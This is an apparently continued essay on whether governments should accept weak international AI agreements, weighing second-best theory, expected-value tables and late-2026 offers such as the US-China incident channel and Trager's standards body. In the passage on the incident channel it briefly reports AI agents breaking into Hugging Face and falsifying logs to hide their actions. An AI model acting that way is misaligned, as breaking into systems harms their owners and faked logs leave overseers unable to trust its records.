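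The version with "the best on offer" is better because governments can only choose between things that might really happen. The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that economists often forgot this. They showed that a real market fell short of a perfect one and concluded that the government should step in, without asking how well a real government would do. Rejecting an AI agreement because it would miss some hidden chips is just as hasty, unless opponents also show that the world would be safer without the agreement.

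But people who reason this way tend to leave out some of the options. A government that turns down today's agreement can wait, build the monitoring equipment that a stronger one would need, slow down its own companies, or keep bargaining. One critic of AI treaties writes that "the absence of a good solution is not an argument for a bad one", and wants a much wider search for better ideas. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the lack of a good treaty is reason enough to accept a weak one, but not to someone who has compared the weak agreement with more searching and still prefers the agreement. AI companies keep working while the search goes on, and governments can usually keep searching after they sign.

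States can also keep bargaining, which is the easiest option to overlook. If either China or the United States knows that the other will sign anything slightly better than nothing, it has no reason to offer more. A government that is willing to walk away may get a better offer, as the United States did when it refused to conclude a new missile treaty until the Soviet Union took down an illegal radar. But holding out only works for a government that can tolerate delay, which is harder for one that fears superintelligence.

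### Is half a good treaty half as good?

The agreement that shares the most features with a good one may not be the least bad. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). An economy does as well as possible only if it meets several conditions at once. If it can't meet one of them, meeting the others may make things worse.

A hypothetical factory pollutes and has no competitors. It can sell *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q* each. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 40 in damage to the neighbours. The net benefit is the goods' value to buyers, minus the cost of making them and the damage.

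| Situation | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | 800 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 | 0 |
| Competition, pollution tax of 40 | 40 | 800 |

The monopolist sells only 40 units to keep the price up, which happens to be the right number once the pollution is counted. Introducing competition without also addressing the pollution eliminates the whole benefit, because the monopolist's limit on output had been offsetting the harm from pollution.

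The parts of an AI agreement can depend on one another in the same way. A cap on chips may work well alongside limits on research but do harm without them. Some apparent weaknesses, such as a short notice period, are also useful.

Lipsey and Lancaster showed that resemblance to the ideal is poor evidence of whether a partial reform is good or bad, so somebody has to work out what each package would do. This is a problem both for people who would refuse any treaty without inspectors and for people who would sign any treaty with a few good clauses.

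### Rotten compromises

Some deals may be wrong even when they are the least bad on offer. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks governments should never make "rotten compromises", which are agreements that set up or maintain an inhuman regime, one based on cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the acceptance of slavery in the United States Constitution. He tolerates most other compromises, including a peace that is less than just.

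Most weak AI agreements are not rotten in this sense. A hotline between Washington and Beijing, for example, does not keep any regime in power. There is a stronger objection to an agreement in which two governments share a monopoly on superintelligence and leave each other free to use it on their own people. The research limits in the MIRI draft could also raise the problem, because a police state might use its duty to monitor scientists as an excuse to watch everyone, with foreign help. On Margalit's view, a lower risk of catastrophe would not justify giving that help. But an absolute ban on such agreements would be hard to maintain if the alternative were human extinction, because the regime's victims would die too.

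The fear that a dictator might cheat on a treaty is different from the fear that states might agree to keep that dictator in power.

### What a weak deal may cost

The most serious cost of a weak agreement may be that it makes a strong one less likely. Suppose that a weak deal would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and that a strong deal later on would cut it by a further 20. If signing the weak deal lowers the chance of the strong one by *d*, the expected gain from signing, in points, is

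3 − 20*d*.

This is positive as long as *d* is below 3/20, or 15 percentage points. If the chance of a strong deal falls from 40 to 30 percent, signing still gains 1 point overall. If it falls to 20 percent, signing loses 1 point. These numbers are invented, and the answer depends only on the ratio between the two cuts:

| Cut from the weak deal | Further cut from the strong deal | Signing pays unless the chance of the strong deal falls by more than |
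|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| 6 points | 20 points | 30 points |
| 3 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| 0.5 points | 20 points | 2.5 points |

The calculation assumes that the strong deal's reduction in risk would be added to the weak one's. If the strong deal instead replaced the weak one and cut the risk by 20 points in total, the limit would be about 11 points rather than 15, starting from a 40 percent chance of a strong deal.

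Someone who gives a strong deal less than a 15 percent chance should sign the weak one even if signing would eliminate that chance. The more likely someone thinks a strong deal is, the more reason they have to hold out for it. A weak deal can also make a strong one more likely. If it raised the chance by 10 percentage points, signing would be worth 5 points instead of 3.

Both effects have happened before. The first limits on ozone-depleting chemicals led to stricter ones, while the partial test ban took away much of the public pressure for a complete one. A fall of 15 points is hard to attribute to the US-Chinese incident channel, an arrangement between officials that can hardly have satisfied voters when so few have heard of it. A treaty that leaders signed on television and called the answer to AI risk could reduce public pressure far more, even if it contained no more than the channel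 does.

### If there is little time

A strong deal is useful only if it takes effect before somebody builds a dangerous system. If it would probably come too late, there is less to lose by signing the weak one:

| Chance that the strong deal would come in time | What it is worth | Signing pays unless its chance falls by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 30 points |
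| 25% | 5 points | 60 points |
| 10% | 2 points | Signing always pays |

Short timelines strongly favour taking whatever is available in the table because it assumes that the weak deal works at once. If the weak deal took so long that its own value also halved, the answer in the second row would go back to 15 points. Negotiating a weak deal can also leave less time for a strong one. If governments have 18 months to act and the same few officials spend six of them on a weak deal, they lose a third of the time they had for a strong one. A short timeline also leaves fewer chances to tighten a weak deal later. It therefore favours deals that are quick to make and start working immediately, rather than weak deals in general.

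Governments seem to think time is short. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain. The institute also said that AI self-improvement without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI in November 2027, but conceded that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

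### What was on offer in late 2026

The United States and China made the most official of the offers in September, but it does not limit what either country may build. The two governments published almost the same sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints side by side. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

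It was unclear at first how much of the channel existed. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, wrote at the end of September that it might amount to Scott Bessent and China's vice premier calling each other. It might also be a more formal project, but Prescott cites reporting which suggested that Trump had not approved one and that China was noncommittal.

A working channel would need a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to share, and probably appoint technical staff to share them. Companies may also fail to notice an incident. According to VOA, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to hide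 what they were doing.

The experts who spoke to VOA mostly expected little more than this. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to make concessions.

The second offer was the understanding on military AI from the Shenzhen summit in November. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes it. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". TechRadar pointed out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much involvement is enough. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets could count as involved. Kitsch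 Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Other governments wanted more, and on 21 September their leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), though neither great power did. The Call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and it asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds. It does not say what those thresholds are, and it creates no agency and binds nobody, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains.

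Britain's own plan, Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact", would keep humans in control of AI systems, make developers report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess them, and spread the benefits of AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the AI Security Institute should publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. But Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that Burnham will probably avoid any big move at the summit and begin private talks instead. One official described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing.

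Companies have also endorsed some principles. King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others attending. They include the idea that developers and users of AI systems should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, so they hardly count as an agreement between states.

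### Start small and build

Several people who think these offers are weak would still accept them, for different reasons. Scher and colleagues want a complete halt, but MIRI suggests smaller steps toward one, such as advance notice of large training runs. On this view, a weak agreement is worth having only if it creates something the next agreement can use and governments go on to make that next agreement.

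Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people are wrong to judge the US-Chinese talks by the standard of arms control. The dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification, and would not change the balance of power or slow either country down. Lonergan compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. By that standard, the channel succeeds if it stops one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for an attack. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also think the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to talk about.

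This is a good defence of the channel, but it also shows that the channel has little to do with superintelligence. Two governments could warn each other about every accident and still race to build it. Prescott thinks the September summit may look like a fatal blunder if a worse incident comes before governments have set real limits.

Trager (2026), a political scientist at Oxford, made a more ambitious proposal in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, and suggests an international standards body that governments could set up within months. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 created the task force in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. The task force assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, but doesn't inspect banks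 itself. It puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list, and banks then avoid those countries for fear of fines and of losing access to dollars. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

An AI body could work similarly. Its standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. Members would refuse to trade AI technology, including chip-making machines and memory, with countries that did not meet these standards. The body could also change its rules quickly, as the task force did when it adopted new ones on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

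According to a Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, Trager would give the United States and China, which own more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power, permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. Trager would start without them if necessary, since American and Chinese companies would have to follow the rules to keep their customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan and elsewhere.

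The plan uses real leverage and needs no new inspectors, but it has gaps. Anyone can read a country's laws, but they don't show whether companies obey them. Trager would get some evidence of compliance from companies that rent out computing power, as the task force does from banks. However, Google builds its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself, and an army's secret data centre has no outside supplier to report on it. Trager accepts that the body could not catch secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections. Because the core group would decide by consensus, the United States or China could also keep itself off the grey list, much as the MIRI draft lets them block inspections.

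### Prepare for after a disaster

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that preventive agreements are close to impossible. The United States needs little from other countries on AI, so it has no reason to make concessions. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and they keep changing their minds as it advances. An agreement that officials reached while they thought AI was about deepfakes would collapse once their leaders realised it was about national power. Leicht says the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer products, almost failed in a similar way when AI became a political issue.

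Leicht therefore expects agreements to follow shocks. The Washington Naval Treaty came only when Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race, and the Iran nuclear deal only when the danger was plain. Researchers should prepare short proposals in advance, divided into parts that ministers can adopt separately at short notice. Haste is also dangerous, and Leicht thinks the Treaty of Versailles went badly wrong partly because angry politicians ignored the experts.

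The essay appears to date from 2025 and is partly out of date. Leicht described the smaller powers as barely aware of AI, but 22 leaders have since signed the Call. However, the United States still shows little interest in binding rules, and in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) still consider most institutions, including governments, too slow for AI.

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI expects Trump and Xi to strike a direct deal only after a disaster. He and his brother Edouard make a similar argument, and want the United States to prepare the tools for enforcing such a deal beforehand. This addresses a weakness in Leicht's plan, because a well-drafted text is not much use in a crisis if nobody can check whether the other side is complying.

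Waiting for a disaster only works if the disaster is bad enough to change minds and mild enough to leave governments able to act. If there is a 40 percent chance of getting such a warning in time, a deal that would cut the risk by 20 percentage points afterwards is worth at most 8 points now. That is still more than the 3 points from the weak deal in the example, so preparing for the stronger deal is well worth doing. But states can prepare for it and still accept the weak one. An incident channel might even help, since two governments that had been sharing information about accidents would be more likely to agree about what had just happened.

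More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies also support preparing. They signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement calls for the tools needed to slow down, but not for a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach was better than panic in a crisis.

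### Slow down without an agreement

A state that refuses a weak agreement can still regulate AI itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, with a regulator able to extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling full self-improvement, with no people involved, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

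Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is generally no more than six to twelve months, so a 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the lead would shrink by less than that, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. They are about six or seven months behind now, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for six more months, the gap might not change much. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

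If that is right, the United States should be more demanding in negotiations, because its alternative to an agreement is better than an open race. If slowing down alone would cut the risk by 5 points, an agreement that cut it by 3 would be worth accepting only if it added to the domestic limits rather than replacing them. But domestic limits would not stop China from continuing at its own pace, and it would still have spies, smuggled chips and its own researchers. An agreement would therefore matter more the longer the slowdown lasted.

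The United States could also try to improve the offer. Salib argues that it should threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that restrains both countries. In November the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Such controls can win concessions only if the United States is prepared to relax them in return. They are also becoming somewhat less effective. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build up its own supply.

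### Those who want no limits

Trump told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Prescott reports. After meeting Xi, he wrote that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful oversight, according to VOA. That month he also said he and Xi were willing to introduce joint guardrails, according to the Bulgarian summary of Trager's article.

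People who think AI poses little danger have little reason to accept the least bad agreement, because they see no benefit in a weak deal to outweigh its drawbacks. An incident channel should still appeal to them, since an AI agent that shuts down a foreign hospital could start a crisis whether or not superintelligence is possible.

Others would welcome limits but think them politically hopeless. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raises the question of whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm Beijing was honouring, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies led. These are good reasons to expect no strong deal soon, but by the 15-point calculation they are also reasons to sign a harmless weak one.

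### Four tests for a partial agreement

A government that is offered a partial agreement should ask whether the parties can verify each other's compliance. Verification matters more when the agreement requires states to give up more. If a state fails to report an accident through a channel for reporting incidents, the other side is no worse off than before the channel existed. But if a state secretly breaks a limit on AI training, the other side may get nothing in return for what it gave up by complying.

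The agreement should also bind rivals equally. Otherwise the careful side holds back alone, which can make the treaty worse than none. Applying the same rule to both sides does not always make the terms equal. A freeze on current chip numbers, for example, would leave the United States permanently ahead.

Members should be able to tighten the agreement without starting again or giving every member a veto. A register, a team of inspectors and a schedule of stricter limits all help. An expiry date can also help, because an agreement that ends after two years can't become permanent by default. But members would lose whatever protection it gave if they failed to replace it, so an expiry date suits agreements that are worth little in themselves.

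Finally, the agreement should not claim to solve more than it does. Overclaiming adds to the hidden loss in the 15-point calculation, because people stop asking for a strong deal when they think they already have one. Stating a larger goal in the text is not enough to prevent this. The preamble of the 1963 test ban said that its members wanted to end all nuclear tests, but most of the public lost interest anyway. When leaders sign, they should say plainly what they have left out and when they will negotiate about it.

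| Offer | Can others check it? | Does it bind rivals equally? | Can members tighten it easily? | Are its claims modest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel | Partly, if companies must report incidents | Yes | Yes, by adding types of incident | Yes |
| Understanding on military AI | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Not until somebody writes it down | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | It contains no firm duties to check | No, neither great power signed | Yes, more leaders can sign and start talks | Yes |
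| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Undecided | Only if both great powers join | Undecided | Undecided |
| Standards body (Trager's proposal) | Laws yes, secret projects no | Only if both great powers join | Quickly, unless one of them objects | Yes |

The incident channel does best, mainly because it requires so little of the two governments. Both should accept it, make their companies report incidents, and avoid calling it a safety agreement. The understanding on military AI does worst, because the governments promise human control over decisions that no outsider can observe, and nobody has published the wording. It would be worth more if they wrote it down and named a few decisions that a machine may never make, starting with the use of nuclear weapons, which they agreed in 2024 to keep under human control.

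The Call requires nothing of its signatories, so there is no harm in signing it. Most of them have no frontier AI company to restrain, but they have markets, chipmaking equipment and votes at the UN. They could use these to set up the body Trager proposes, which would reach American and Chinese companies even if it could not reach secret state projects.

The Manchester Compact is the riskiest of the five, because it would come with a summit, a signing ceremony and a year of publicity. Burnham's principles include independent verification. If the final text keeps it and both great powers sign, the compact could pass all four tests. If negotiators drop it to win American support, the result will be a famous agreement that nobody can check, the kind of weak deal most likely to prevent a better one.
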